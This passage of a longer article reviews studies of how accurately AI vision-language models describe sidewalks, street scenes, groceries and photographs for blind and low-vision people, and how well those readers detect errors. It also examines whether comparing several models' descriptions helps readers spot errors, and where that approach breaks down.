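The intervals were reliable but wide. On one image, GPT-5.2 most often answered 2.0 metres, exactly the legal minimum. Its 30 answers gave an interval of about 1.55 to 2.44 metres, which the correction widened to 0.75 to 2.77 metres. That range includes sidewalks less than half the required width as well as sidewalks that easily meet the requirement.

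An interval shows whether a sidewalk meets the 2.0-metre standard only if all of it lies on one side of 2.0 metres. If every interval had the same shape as this one, GPT-5.2's usual answer would have to be at least 3.25 metres to show that a sidewalk meets the standard, and below 1.23 metres to show that it doesn't. The narrowest sidewalk in the study measured 0.9 metres and the models tend to answer too high, so answers below 1.23 metres are probably rare. The method can therefore confirm that some wide sidewalks meet the standard, but it will seldom show that a narrow one fails it.

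The researchers corrected for overestimation by lowering the bottom end of that interval by 0.80 metres but raising the top by only 0.33. Suppose the true width nearly always lies between 1 metre below a model's estimate and 0.2 metres above it. A correction of the same size at both ends has to allow a full metre each way, which makes the interval 2 metres long. Correcting each end separately makes it 1.2 metres long, because the top end only has to allow for 0.2 metres.

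| Model | Same correction at both ends | Separate corrections | Shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.13 m | 2.01 m | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.87 m | 2.27 m | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.71 m | 2.75 m | 26% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 4.59 m | 3.07 m | 33% |

The models with the strongest bias improved the most. Separate corrections made almost no difference for the slopes, where the errors were fairly balanced between too high and too low.

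The study's figures also allow a rough check of how much the photographs contributed. If the measurements follow a bell curve, 90 per cent of them lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the local average. Someone could therefore give that average and range for every sidewalk without looking at any picture.

| Feature | Usual limit | Best model, 90% interval | Same answer for every sidewalk |
|---|---|---|---|
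| Width | 2.0 m | ± 1.0 m | ± 2.2 m |
| Lengthwise slope | 3.18° | ± 3.6° | ± 4.3° |
| Cross slope | 1.15° | ± 4.1° | ± 4.0° |

On this estimate, GPT-5.2 gets real information about width from the picture and a little about lengthwise slope. For cross slope, the best model does no better than guessing without the photograph. A camera pointed along the sidewalk shows very little of the sidewalk's sideways tilt, so a better model might not help much.

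The models erred differently on surface condition, which was graded by letter. Three of them almost never answered A. GPT-5.2's most frequent answer was B for 383 of the 412 sidewalks that the researcher had graded A, and on 70 per cent of all images, none of its 30 answers was the correct grade. For letter grades, conformal prediction produces a set of possible grades instead of an interval. With answers like these, it can reach the guaranteed 90 per cent coverage only by listing all five grades for every image, which makes the set useless. GPT-5.2's most frequent grade was correct for 21 per cent of images, whereas answering A every time would have been correct for 80 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash, the fourth model, did better at 62 per cent, but this was still less accurate than always answering A.

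Thirty width answers for one image cost 3 to 12 cents from the two commercial models and took between 50 seconds and three and a half minutes. That is acceptable for a city deciding which sidewalks to inspect first, but too slow for a person waiting for a description.

### A wheelchair on a Florida campus

Models appear to do better in a University of Florida study, largely because its test was less demanding. In *Do VLMs See What Sensors Feel?*, Wang, Hagen and colleagues (2026) had models rate the wheelchair accessibility of 407 Google Street View locations on the campus, on a scale from 10 to 50. They compared the ratings with dwell time, the number of seconds a wheelchair with a GPS phone attached stayed around each location.

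The researchers measured agreement with the correlation coefficient r, which is −1 when one quantity falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises and 0 when there is no straight-line relationship. If the ratings are accurate, longer dwell times should go with lower ratings and r should be negative. With a general prompt, the strongest model, InternVL3-78B, reached −0.40. When the researchers supplied extracts from accessibility standards and criteria from wheelchair users and professionals, r strengthened to −0.54. The square of r gives the share of the variation in dwell time associated with the ratings, and it rose from 16 to 29 per cent. GPT-4.1 also improved, from −0.38 to −0.46, while the smallest models stayed near zero.

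InternVL3-78B did worse (−0.21) when it was asked one overall question instead of ten specific ones. In a separate test on 246 locations, ordinary views to the side worked better than whole panoramas (−0.41 against −0.25), which supports cropping panoramas before a model describes them.

The ratings were best at identifying the worst locations. The 20 locations that InternVL3-78B ranked lowest were all among the 10% with the longest dwell times. A random selection of 20 would include about two such locations. This result is useful for an accessibility office that can inspect only 20 places, provided that a long dwell time indicates a barrier.

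A slow spot may often contain no barrier, because a wheelchair also stops at traffic lights, for crowds, and while the people with it decide which way to go. A well-built crossing with ramps and a signal can produce a long wait, so a model that rightly rates it highly is marked wrong, and a model that rates it poorly because of heavy traffic gets undeserved credit. Places a wheelchair can't enter, such as a flight of steps, may be missing from the data, because the phone recorded only routes the wheelchair could travel. The rider was also able-bodied and was pushed by a researcher, so someone who uses a wheelchair every day might slow down in different places. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these problems and did not check independently whether the slow spots contained barriers.

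The two studies don't contradict each other, because correlation doesn't measure the kind of error that did the most damage in Seoul. A model that made every sidewalk one metre too wide would have a correlation of 1 with the measurements, and would still pass many sidewalks that are narrower than the law requires. Ratings can therefore be good enough for deciding where to inspect first but useless for deciding whether a particular sidewalk complies.

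### Which record to trust

Laser measurements are better ground truth than dwell times because they are much closer to what a pedestrian wants to know. The Seoul team surveyed each sidewalk on the same day they photographed it, after taking the photographs, so the street had no time to change. The surface grade is their weakest record because it depends on one person's judgement. The prompt defined grade A as new or like new, and grade B as not entirely smooth but uniform. A second inspector might well have given a B to some of the 412 surfaces graded A, which would have made the models look more accurate.

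Official records can also be inaccurate. In *RampNet*, O'Meara, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared the kerb-ramp records of eight US cities with aerial photographs. The recorded positions were good in three cities, acceptable in four and poor in Seattle. They used the three good sets to label ramps automatically in Street View panoramas, then checked the result against 1,000 panoramas they had labelled by hand. The automatic labels were right 94.0 per cent of the time and covered 92.5 per cent of the hand-labelled ramps. In a sample of 100 disagreements, 43 involved something visually ambiguous, 27 a blocked view and 17 a conflict with the city's data.

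The blocked views show why the choice matters. If a parked van hides a ramp, someone labelling the picture will not mark it, although the city's record may list it. The description "no ramp is visible" is then true of the photograph, and graders who work only from images, as SceneScout's did apart from the map data, would mark it correct. But it would mislead a person planning a route, who needs to know whether the corner has a ramp.

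Neither study tested free descriptions. The Seoul prompts required a number and didn't let the models answer that they couldn't tell, whereas a model writing its own text can choose a vague word or leave the subject out. SceneScout's sample output describes the sidewalks at one intersection as wide. A model that overestimates widths may use that word too readily, but neither team checked any sentences like this. Lieu and colleagues also had to drop kerb ramps and tactile paving, which matter a good deal to blind pedestrians, because nearly all of those they found complied with the rules. They have released the photographs and measurements, so another team could ask newer models to describe the same sidewalks in their own words and check each claim about width or slope.

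## Experiments on whether blind people notice wrong descriptions

The SceneScout user who doubted the Figueroa Avenue sign could do so because he knew the local streets. It is less clear how often users miss such errors, because neither street-view study systematically counted the wrong statements that users caught. Three experiments with other kinds of pictures come closer to measuring this. They used photographs on Twitter, groceries that people photographed at home, and snapshots that blind people had taken to get help with a question. The AI systems tested date from 2016 to 2024 and have all been replaced by newer ones, but readers still have much the same difficulty noticing errors.

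### A skateboarder and a tennis racquet

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2016, presented at the CHI conference in 2017) first studied six blind Twitter users, two of whom had minimal light perception. Each participant went through 14 tweets with images and one-sentence captions from Microsoft's captioning service of the time. Six captions were mostly accurate, four were correct but left out something important, and four were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that a computer had written the captions and that some would be wrong. They also explained the disclaimers, such as "I'm not really confident, but I think it's...".

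Participants believed many of the wrong captions anyway. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton disputed the idea that the country's best days were behind it. The photograph showed her walking onto a stage, but according to the caption it was probably a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman suggested that the caption would fit the tweet if the skateboarder was an older man. Another tweet, from the *New York Times*, was about Italy's treatment of gay people. Its image showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, one with his arm around the other, but the caption described a person holding a tennis racquet. One participant guessed that the tennis player was gay. Another became curious about the article and wanted to know how a tennis racquet was relevant.

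These participants noticed that the picture and the tweet didn't seem to belong together, but they looked for the explanation in the tweet or the article rather than questioning the caption. A reader can miss a wrong description by not noticing a mismatch, or by noticing it and not suspecting the description.

People's accounts of their own caution did not reliably predict what they did. The woman with the skateboard theory said she trusted captions only half the time and normally checked a picture with her daughter before sharing it, but she also said she would probably have retweeted Clinton's message as a photo of a skateboarder. The man who wondered about the tennis racquet could imagine that it was really a badminton racket or a beach ball. He expected small errors, but the picture showed two marble statues. Another woman said, "I have to trust them because I don't have any form of reference".

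### Four wordings of the same doubt

MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 visually impaired Twitter users in the United States, aged 20 to 66. Each read ten tweets with captions, again after a warning that the captions might be wrong. The captions were the same for everyone, but the disclaimer in front came in four versions, and each person received one version at random. For a caption about a cat on a kitchen counter, the versions were:

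| | Stresses being right | Stresses being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In numbers | "There's an 80% chance that's..." | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's..." |
| In words | "I'm really confident..." | "There's a small chance I could be wrong, but..." |

Four of the captions fitted their tweets well, four fitted badly, and two were in between. All four badly fitting captions were at least partly wrong.

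Participants rated their overall trust in the captions at 3.9 out of 5. Neither the wording nor the choice of numbers or words in the disclaimer significantly affected this rating. But stressing the chance of error did have an effect when the researchers looked at the two kinds of caption separately.

| Caption and rating | Stresses being right | Stresses being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fits badly: trust (1 to 3) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
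| Fits badly: helped me understand the image (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Fits well: helped me understand the image (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The wording did not significantly affect trust in well-fitting captions. MacLeod and colleagues recommend stressing the chance of error, because doing so made people rely less on captions that seemed odd and more on captions that seemed right.

The effects were small. Even with the more cautious wording, badly fitting captions scored 3.4 for helping people understand the image, above the middle of the scale, though all of them were wrong. The evidence is also weaker than the paper's significance tests suggest. The published statistics imply that the tests treated each person's four ratings as coming from four different people.

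A bigger problem is that two of the four captions that fitted well also named something that wasn't in the picture. One accompanied a request for wildlife photographs and described a bear swimming, but the picture showed two otters. The other accompanied a supermarket's tweet about summer entertaining and described a plate of food with broccoli, but the dish was pasta with pesto and basil. Both errors are plausible. People found the four captions, as a group, more helpful when the wording stressed the chance of error. The researchers count greater reliance on this group as a benefit, which seems wrong for the two inaccurate captions. They don't publish ratings for each caption, so we can't tell how many people doubted those two.

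A disclaimer is also only as reliable as the confidence score it expresses. The service assigned 94 per cent confidence to the broccoli caption and 98 per cent to a caption that described an alligator on a golf course as a horse. As a result, some participants in the groups whose wording was supposed to stress the chance of error read "There's no way I'm wrong about this" before a false caption.

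### Hedging in longer descriptions

The recommendation is hard to apply to today's tools. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) points out that the 2017 wordings depended on an explicit confidence score, which closed commercial models don't supply with their descriptions. A single disclaimer is also of little use for a paragraph that mixes reliable and unreliable claims. If a description of a crossing opens with "I may be wrong", the reader still has to guess whether the warning applies to the crosswalk, the signal or the pharmacy.

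Models rarely express uncertainty unprompted. In *CANVAS* (2026), a study of computer-written descriptions of art, no model expressed uncertainty in more than 10 per cent of its descriptions. *Playing telephone with generative models* (2025) reports that neither of two models disclosed any uncertainty about its chart descriptions by default. When the researcher asked Claude afterwards, it listed several points it wasn't confident about, though it had stated all of them with high certainty.

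When a model does hedge, the exact phrase strongly affects how often people rely on its answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this by varying how answers began.

| Opening | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "fairly sure" differ by 16 points, even though they mean nearly the same thing. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that individuals also differ considerably in how much doubt they read into such words. A strong hedge clearly makes people doubt an answer, but it does so even when the answer is correct, and a tool that hedged every sentence this way would be useless for planning a walk. *More Than Just Access* (2026) suggests letting users choose a more cautious mode for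 tasks such as navigation, which at least limits this problem to situations where errors are serious.

### Groceries in the hand

The Twitter experiment measured trust and helpfulness, but didn't count the errors people caught. Hong and Kacorri (2024) did count them in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*. They sent 15 grocery products to the homes of 12 blind people. Three were totally blind, and the others had some light perception or were legally blind. Participants heard the list of products, picked them up in random order, photographed each one with a phone app and heard the app's name for it. They then said whether the name was right and how certain they were. Everyone went through all 15 products twice.

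The app used a version of InceptionV3, an older kind of image classifier that chooses a label from a fixed list and can't write descriptions. The app was right 76 per cent of the time. Participants noticed 49 per cent of its errors on average, but the share varied widely from person to person (the standard deviation was 32 percentage points).

| Participant's judgement | Certain or very certain |
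|---|---|
| Accepted a correct name | 90% |
| Accepted a wrong name | 84% |
| Rejected a wrong name | 76% |
| Rejected a correct name | 40% |

People were nearly as confident in the errors they accepted as in the correct names, so asking them how sure they are would do little to reveal the errors they missed.

Participants caught some errors by checking products by hand. Based on the published averages, about 86 per cent of the names they accepted were right, compared with about 77 per cent of all the names they judged. The check worked when the wrong product felt different. One man could tell a carton of chicken broth from a can of diced tomatoes because the broth was more liquid. Coca-Cola and Diet Coke come in cans of the same shape and weight, so participants could not detect a mix-up by touch. One woman noticed that the app had confused two flavours of sparkling water only when it called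 both cans apricot.

Participants decided faster with practice, averaging 6.8 seconds in the first round and 4.2 in the second, but they didn't get better at noticing errors. The share they noticed went from 51 to 46 per cent, which is not a significant change. They were also less certain in the second round, partly because the app sometimes gave the same product a different name. Yet eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify. That isn't surprising, since they weren't told at the time when they had missed an error, and people often don't find out in daily life either. In the interviews beforehand, participants described their use of various recognition apps, and in nine of 20 cases they said they never checked the output. One man said, "If it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it."

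The app's other response was "Don't know", which it gave when its confidence was too low. Participants reacted sensibly, usually by turning the product round and taking another picture. They knew from this response that they needed to check, but had no such cue when the app gave a wrong name.

### Blurry photographs and confident answers

Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, studied answers written in full sentences and paragraphs. They took 600 photographs and questions from VizWiz, a collection contributed by blind people seeking help with everyday tasks. Many of the pictures are blurred or miss the object in question. Human experts and six models of the time wrote answers. Twenty blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people then judged a selection of the answers by the experts, GPT-4V and Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision.

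Blind readers judged the answers from all three sources likely to be correct, giving them an average plausibility score of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sighted readers who could see the photographs rated Gemini's answers as significantly less correct than the others. Gemini also scored well below GPT-4V, at 0.46 against 0.68, when GPT-4 compared the answers with short ones from crowd workers.

Huh and colleagues report that blind readers tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted readers did. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because sighted people with the photograph were judging correctness, while everyone else could only judge plausibility. But the missing photograph may not explain the whole gap, because Huh and colleagues cite the gap as a reason not to use sighted people without the photograph as stand-ins for blind readers. Blind readers' ratings were also high when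 they had first heard a brief description of the photograph.

In interviews, the blind readers said that extensive detail made an answer seem more correct and that expressions of uncertainty made it seem less so. Answers from GPT-4V and the experts often included a caveat that the picture was too blurry to be sure. Gemini's answers usually didn't, and readers trusted them even though they were short.

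This rewards the wrong behaviour. Crowd workers had marked 230 of the 600 questions as unanswerable. GPT-4V said that it couldn't answer in 82 per cent of these cases, the experts in 57 per cent and Gemini in 14 per cent. The experts answered 99 of these questions, so the crowd workers' labels are only approximate. One person photographed a packet of non-dairy cheese and asked for the expiry date. GPT-4V and the expert both replied that they couldn't read it, but Gemini gave a plausible date, 06 05 2023.

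Telling Gemini to abstain when the picture wasn't good enough raised the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained from 14 to 51 per cent. It also abstained needlessly more often, and the share of its abstentions that were justified fell from 78 to 65 per cent. SceneScout's prompt, by contrast, required the model to make a statement about audible signals.

### Why a plausible error sounds right

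A worked example, with invented numbers, shows why readers have so little to go on. Suppose that 80 per cent of downtown crossings have a pedestrian signal. A model reports one at 95 per cent of the crossings that have it and at 50 per cent of those that don't, because it has learnt that such places usually do. For 100 crossings:

| | Signal there | No signal there |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports a signal | 76 | 10 |
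| Model reports none | 4 | 10 |

The chance that a reported signal is real follows from Bayes' rule:

P(real | reported) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.76 / 0.86 ≈ 0.88

So 12 per cent of the reported signals don't exist. The model describes them in the same kind of sentence as the real ones, and nothing in the text marks them as false. Even a reader who knew all these rates could only give each report an 88 per cent chance of being true. Her trust would be calibrated on average, but she couldn't tell which ten reports were false.

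Her sense that a signal sounds right doesn't help either, because it rests on the same fact as the model's guess, that downtown crossings usually have signals. She could have put the chance of a signal at 80 per cent before reading the description, which added only eight percentage points.

The model's reports of signals would be less reliable where signals are rarer. If its error rates were the same in a suburb where only 30 per cent of crossings have a signal, just 45 per cent of the signals it reported would be real. A visitor who had always lived downtown would probably find those reports as believable as the ones from downtown.

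Now suppose the model reports a grand piano on the pavement. Say one street photograph in 10,000 contains one, and the model reports it 95 per cent of the time when it is there and 0.1 per cent of the time when it isn't. Then 10,000 photographs produce about one true report and ten false ones, so a reported piano is real only about 9 per cent of the time. The model is 500 times less likely to report an absent piano than an absent signal, but the reader accepts the signal and rightly doubts the piano at once, without needing to know any error rates.

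*SPICA* (2024) studied a tool that describes the objects in a video to blind viewers. One participant was told there was an accordion in a kitchen, decided that there probably wasn't, and guessed that it was a cutting board or a washcloth. Another doubted a description of two people because he could hear only one voice, and the neighbouring frames supported him. But when an object made no sound and wasn't mentioned in the description of the whole frame, viewers couldn't resolve the error and usually moved on.

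As the skateboarder example shows, an odd object in a caption doesn't guarantee that people will recognize the caption is wrong. People often post strange pictures on Twitter, so a strange caption there may well be true. A correct description is less likely to include an accordion in a kitchen.

### How far this applies to streets

None of the three experiments used street-level imagery as its main material, though VizWiz contains at least one Google Street View picture. The 49 per cent figure depends on which groceries the researchers chose, and they deliberately included several that were nearly identical. It therefore can't be used as the share of street errors that blind people notice.

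Someone planning a trip at home would probably notice a smaller share of plausible errors than the people in these experiments did. The Twitter users had the tweet, whose author had presumably seen the picture, and the grocery shoppers had the product in their hands and a list of 15 possible names. A reader at home can't touch a pole on a distant corner and has no list of what might be on it. Street View photographs are mostly sharper than the snapshots in VizWiz, which should reduce the number of errors but doesn't make the remaining ones easier to notice.

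Better models could make readers worse judges of reliability. Suppose a model makes ten absurd errors and ten plausible ones in a batch of descriptions, and a reader notices eight of the absurd errors and one of the plausible ones. She catches nine and misses 11. Its successor makes two absurd errors and eight plausible ones, and she notices each kind at the same rate as before. She now catches two or three and misses seven or eight. The successor makes half as many errors, but the number she notices has fallen by nearly three-quarters, while the number she misses has fallen by less than a third. If she judges by the errors she notices, she will overestimate the improvement.

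Cautious wording would help on a street only if it appeared more often with false claims than with true ones. In the example above, "There may be a pedestrian signal" would be valuable if the model wrote it for most of the ten false reports and few of the 76 true ones, but useless if it wrote it for all 86. Confidence scores can fail badly at separating false claims from true ones, as the alligator described as a horse shows.

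People may explain errors away differently with street imagery. Liu and colleagues cite research in which blind users of description tools often blamed their own photograph for a wrong answer when little was at stake. A street-view user didn't take the photograph, so she can't blame her own aim, but she may know that it is a few years old. If the description mentions a signal at a corner and she finds none there, she can reasonably suppose that the city has removed it.

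## Nine descriptions instead of one: an experiment in exposing errors

A reader who has only one description can't tell which of its sentences to doubt. Some blind people therefore run the same picture through several apps and look for contradictions, which takes time. Chen and colleagues built a prototype that automates this comparison and tested it with 15 blind and low-vision people. They presented the results in October 2025 at ASSETS, a conference on accessible computing.

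### From nine descriptions to a summary

The prototype sends an image and a question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three times each. (Their developers have since released newer models.) A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compares the nine answers, working only from the text.

To illustrate the steps with an invented example, suppose the woman planning her walk asks about the crossing. As before, it has marked crosswalks but no pedestrian signal, and the pharmacy is on the right, up a flight of steps.

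1. The three models write nine descriptions. One from GPT-4o includes the sentence "There is a pedestrian signal on the far corner, and a pharmacy on your left." One from Claude includes "On your right is a pharmacy with steps up to the door."
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro splits every description into single facts, such as "there is a pharmacy" and "the pharmacy is on the left".
3. It groups the facts that concern the same subject. Different wordings of one fact count as the same, and conflicting facts go into one sentence, joined by "or". The result is a merged description that shows how many times each model stated each fact:

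> The crossing has marked crosswalks (3 of 3 GPT, 3 of 3 Gemini, 3 of 3 Claude). There is a pedestrian signal on the far corner (3 of 3 GPT, 3 of 3 Gemini, 2 of 3 Claude). A pharmacy is on the left (3 of 3 GPT, 1 of 3 Gemini) or on the right (2 of 3 Gemini, 3 of 3 Claude). Steps lead up to its door (1 of 3 Claude).

4. It turns the merged description into a shorter summary under three headings.

| Heading in the summary | Claim | Is it true? |
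|---|---|---|
| Agreements | There are marked crosswalks | Yes |
| Agreements | There is a pedestrian signal on the far corner | No |
| Disagreements | The pharmacy is on the left (GPT) or the right (Claude), and Gemini gives both | It is on the right |
| Unique mentions | Steps lead up to the pharmacy door (Claude) | Yes |

The summary gives her a good reason to check which side the pharmacy is on, whereas a single description from GPT-4o would have put it on the left. But the false pedestrian signal now looks well supported, and the real steps look doubtful because only one description mentions them.

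Users can replace the counts with percentages or phrases such as "moderately supported", or turn them off. Percentages don't show whether support comes from one model or several. In the paper's example of a living room, only GPT-4o mentions books, but it does so all three times, which gives them 33 per cent support. Three models mentioning the books once each would also give 33 per cent, although agreement between different models is usually better evidence than one model repeating itself.

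Nine descriptions are also a small sample. If each had an even chance of putting the pharmacy on the left or the right, the more common answer would still have 64 per cent support on average, because nine descriptions can't split evenly and chance often makes the split more lopsided than five to four. Khanbayov and Kurban prove more generally that the most common answer in a small sample tends to look better supported than it is.

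Merging the descriptions can also introduce errors. The paper's sample summary lists the living room's "traditional atmosphere" as something the models agree on, then lists Claude's remark that the room is traditional or vintage as a unique mention. Chen and colleagues don't report how often Gemini 2.5 Pro made this kind of mistake.

### Fifteen readers and nine difficult images

Nine of the participants were totally blind and six had some light perception. All used screen readers and had experience with AI image descriptions.

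The researchers chose nine images likely to make the models' descriptions vary. Three were hard for models to interpret: a map of Americans' European ancestry, a chart of alcohol references in Taylor Swift's lyrics, and a washing-machine panel. Another three were poor photographs of a chart on a screen, some medication and a baseball card. The last three each came with a question of taste, such as whether a shirt and trousers matched. Six of the images came from VizWiz and three from Reddit, and none showed a street.

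Each participant went through three images with a single description, three with a list of all nine descriptions, and three with both the merged description and the summary. Because those two always appeared together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out anything in the text that seemed unreliable, and then rated the text's reliability. "Unreliable" covered claims that were probably false, claims that nobody could verify from the image, and opinions. The researchers later compared the flagged claims with the images.

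### More accurate, or only more suspicious?

Participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims per image with a single description, 2.24 with the list and 2.62 with the merged forms. Both increases over the single description were statistically significant, but Chen and colleagues report no significant difference between the list and the merged forms.

These averages include flags that were wrong. The full counts, from 45 viewings in each condition, are more informative.

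| Flagged claims | One description | List of nine | Merged forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flag: the claim was false | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Correct flag: the image could not settle the claim | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Wrong flag | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinion | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comment | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **24** | **101** | **118** |
| Correct, as a share of flags judged right or wrong | 78% | 80% | 88% |

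Correct flags increased about fivefold between the single description and the merged forms, from 18 to 91, while wrong flags rose from 5 to 13. The share of flags that were correct therefore rose from 78 to 88 per cent. If participants had only become more suspicious, that share would probably have fallen, because they would have flagged more true claims as well. But the rise is weak evidence that people became more precise, because the 78 per cent is based on only 23 flags and could easily be 15 points too high or too low.

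Flags on false claims increased the most, ninefold. With a single description, participants correctly flagged a false claim only about once in every six viewings, even though the researchers had picked images that are difficult for models. Much of what the participants did flag was speculation, which a reader can sometimes recognise from the wording, unlike a false number on a map.

The merged forms helped most with the three images that were hard for models to interpret. Participants made 29 correct flags using the merged forms, compared with 18 using the list and four using a single description. For the questions of taste, they made 13 with the merged forms and 12 with the list.

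A reader can correctly flag a claim without learning the truth. If one description says a country has five million people and another says eight million, at least one figure is wrong. The reader is right to flag the number but may not know which figure to believe. The study did not test whether participants ended up with the right answer to the question about the image.

### Why the share of errors found is unknown

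To say what share of the errors people found, one would need to know how many errors there were:

share found = errors correctly flagged / all errors in the text

The paper gives only the numerator. The denominator, the number of mistakes a reader could find, probably differed between conditions, because nine descriptions contain far more claims than one and therefore more mistakes. The merged description keeps every distinct claim, including those that appear only once.

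Two invented cases show how much this matters. For simplicity, count every unreliable claim as an error.

| Errors in each text | Found with one description | Found with the merged forms |
|---|---|---|
| Three in both | 18 of 135 (13%) | 91 of 135 (67%) |
| One in the single description, five in the merged forms | 18 of 45 (40%) | 91 of 225 (40%) |

In the first case, people became five times better at finding errors. In the second, they were no better, and flagged more claims only because there were more errors to find. The real improvement is probably somewhere in between, since 40 per cent seems high for people who had so few clues in a single text. The researchers could have settled this by counting the errors in each text, since they had the images and descriptions.

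### What made people doubt a claim

With a single description, participants had to judge the text by its style. They gave lack of detail as the reason for 13 of their 24 flags. One woman knew the picture showed a graph and asked why the description included nothing about the x-axis. Five more flags were due to tentative wording, and four to participants' experience with the mistakes such models make.

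The blind readers interviewed by Huh and colleagues also distrusted vague or tentative answers, but neither vagueness nor tentativeness is a good sign of error. A description that leaves out the x-axis can still be entirely correct. One participant judged the description of the Taylor Swift chart very reliable because it contained no phrases like "perhaps" or "there may be", but it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

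With nine descriptions, inconsistency replaced almost every other reason for flagging, accounting for 97 of the 101 flags in the list condition and 112 of the 118 with the merged forms. Inconsistency is a better sign of error than the reasons it replaced. Some participants also considered the size of the difference. One ignored small discrepancies on the map but became suspicious when the figure for British ancestry jumped.

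Inconsistency also led people to doubt true claims. Only some descriptions of the map mentioned Romania, so one woman flagged that information as unreliable, though it was correct. The map contained so many numbers that different descriptions picked different ones. Descriptions of a busy street have the same problem, and the details that only one model mentions may be the ones a pedestrian needs most. A participant looking at the chart on the screen found that only one description mentioned its axes. He said this was the information he needed, but he couldn't tell whether it was right.

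Comparing descriptions also seems to have made people less alert to other signs of error. All 24 flags on single descriptions had a reason other than inconsistency, but only four flags on the lists and six on the merged forms did, even though vague and tentative phrases still appeared in both. Participants may have run out of time, since they had much more to read in the same four minutes. Either way, they were unlikely to question a claim that appeared in all nine descriptions.

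### Lower trust

Participants rated the reliability of a single description at 5.78 out of 7 on average, the list at 4.76 and the merged forms at 3.93. Before the task, they had rated AI image descriptions in general at 4.56. They therefore trusted a single description of a deliberately difficult image more than they said they usually trusted such tools.

Less trust was probably appropriate for these images, but the paper doesn't compare ratings of accurate and inaccurate descriptions, so it can't show that trust was better calibrated. A tool that made every description look doubtful would also have lowered the ratings. Trust might stay high, as it should, when the merged forms describe a clear photograph that all three models described correctly, but the experiment included no easy images to test this.

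### When all the models make the same mistake

Comparing the descriptions exposes an error only if at least one of them differs. The models may all report a pedestrian signal that isn't there because they have all learnt that downtown crossings usually have one.

In the earlier example, 80 of 100 downtown crossings had a signal. The model reported one at 95 per cent of those and at 50 per cent of the others, so 12 per cent of the signals it reported did not exist. Suppose three models have these same error rates. If their mistakes are independent, all three will report a missing signal only 0.5³ = 12.5 per cent of the time, and the share of false reports among the signals they agree on falls to

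(0.20 × 0.125) / (0.80 × 0.95³ + 0.20 × 0.125) ≈ 3.5 per cent

If the models always make the same mistakes, the share stays at 12 per cent. The reader sees full agreement in both cases, but when the models share their mistakes, that agreement makes her more confident without making the signal any more likely to exist.

There is good evidence that models share errors of this kind. Vo, Dang and colleagues (*Vision Language Models are Biased*, 2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a third leg to a chicken. Five models from three companies, including the Claude 3.7 Sonnet that Chen and colleagues used, gave the expected but wrong answer 75.7 per cent of the time. Even if three models with this error rate erred independently, all three would give the expected wrong answer to about 43 per cent of the questions. Removing the background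 raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the background caused some of the errors.

Newer models still have this weakness. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used generated images, such as a laboratory with a toaster where the microscope should be. The researchers kept only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had got wrong, then tested six recent models, whose average scores ranged from 18 to 31 per cent. Because of that selection, the scores don't show how often models fail on ordinary pictures, but they do suggest that models from different companies often fail on the same questions. GPT-5.4 got 1 per cent of the misplaced-object cases right and Claude 4.6 got 10 per cent, although a case counted only if the model answered all four questions about it correctly.

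Those images were designed to contradict expectations, which most streets don't do. But *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) found overlapping errors on more general tests. Different models tended to make little use of the same images, and they were most often wrong about those images. The correlation averaged 0.51 for models from the same family and 0.37 for models from different families. Using models from three companies therefore helps, but the models are still far from independent.

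More accurate models may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared wrong answers to multiple-choice text questions and found that accurate models were more likely than weak ones to choose the same wrong option. Their remaining mistakes are also harder for another model to spot. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people check sentences that various models wrote about photographs. GPT-5 made errors in only 6.5 per cent of its sentences, but these were often subtle. The researchers then asked other models to score how well each sentence matched its image, and measured how well the scores separated wrong sentences from correct ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Gemini 3 Pro, the best checker, reached 85 on captions from an older model but 76 on GPT-5's. No checker scored above 62 on Gemini 3 Pro's own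 captions.

Agreement between models can still be useful. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) had four models read eye-test charts and treated their most common answer as correct. Ranking the models by agreement with that answer gave almost the same result as ranking them by their real accuracy (r = 0.998). The exception was a chart on which every symbol pointed right. The models tended to answer "right" anyway, so their agreement on that chart was not evidence that they had read it.

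Chen and colleagues don't discuss the possibility that all the models are wrong together. They come closest when they note that all three were reluctant to describe people's appearance, which left little variation to show. One participant said that the list of agreements made her feel "pretty secure", because it meant high confidence. It would also be natural to feel secure about the false pedestrian signal.

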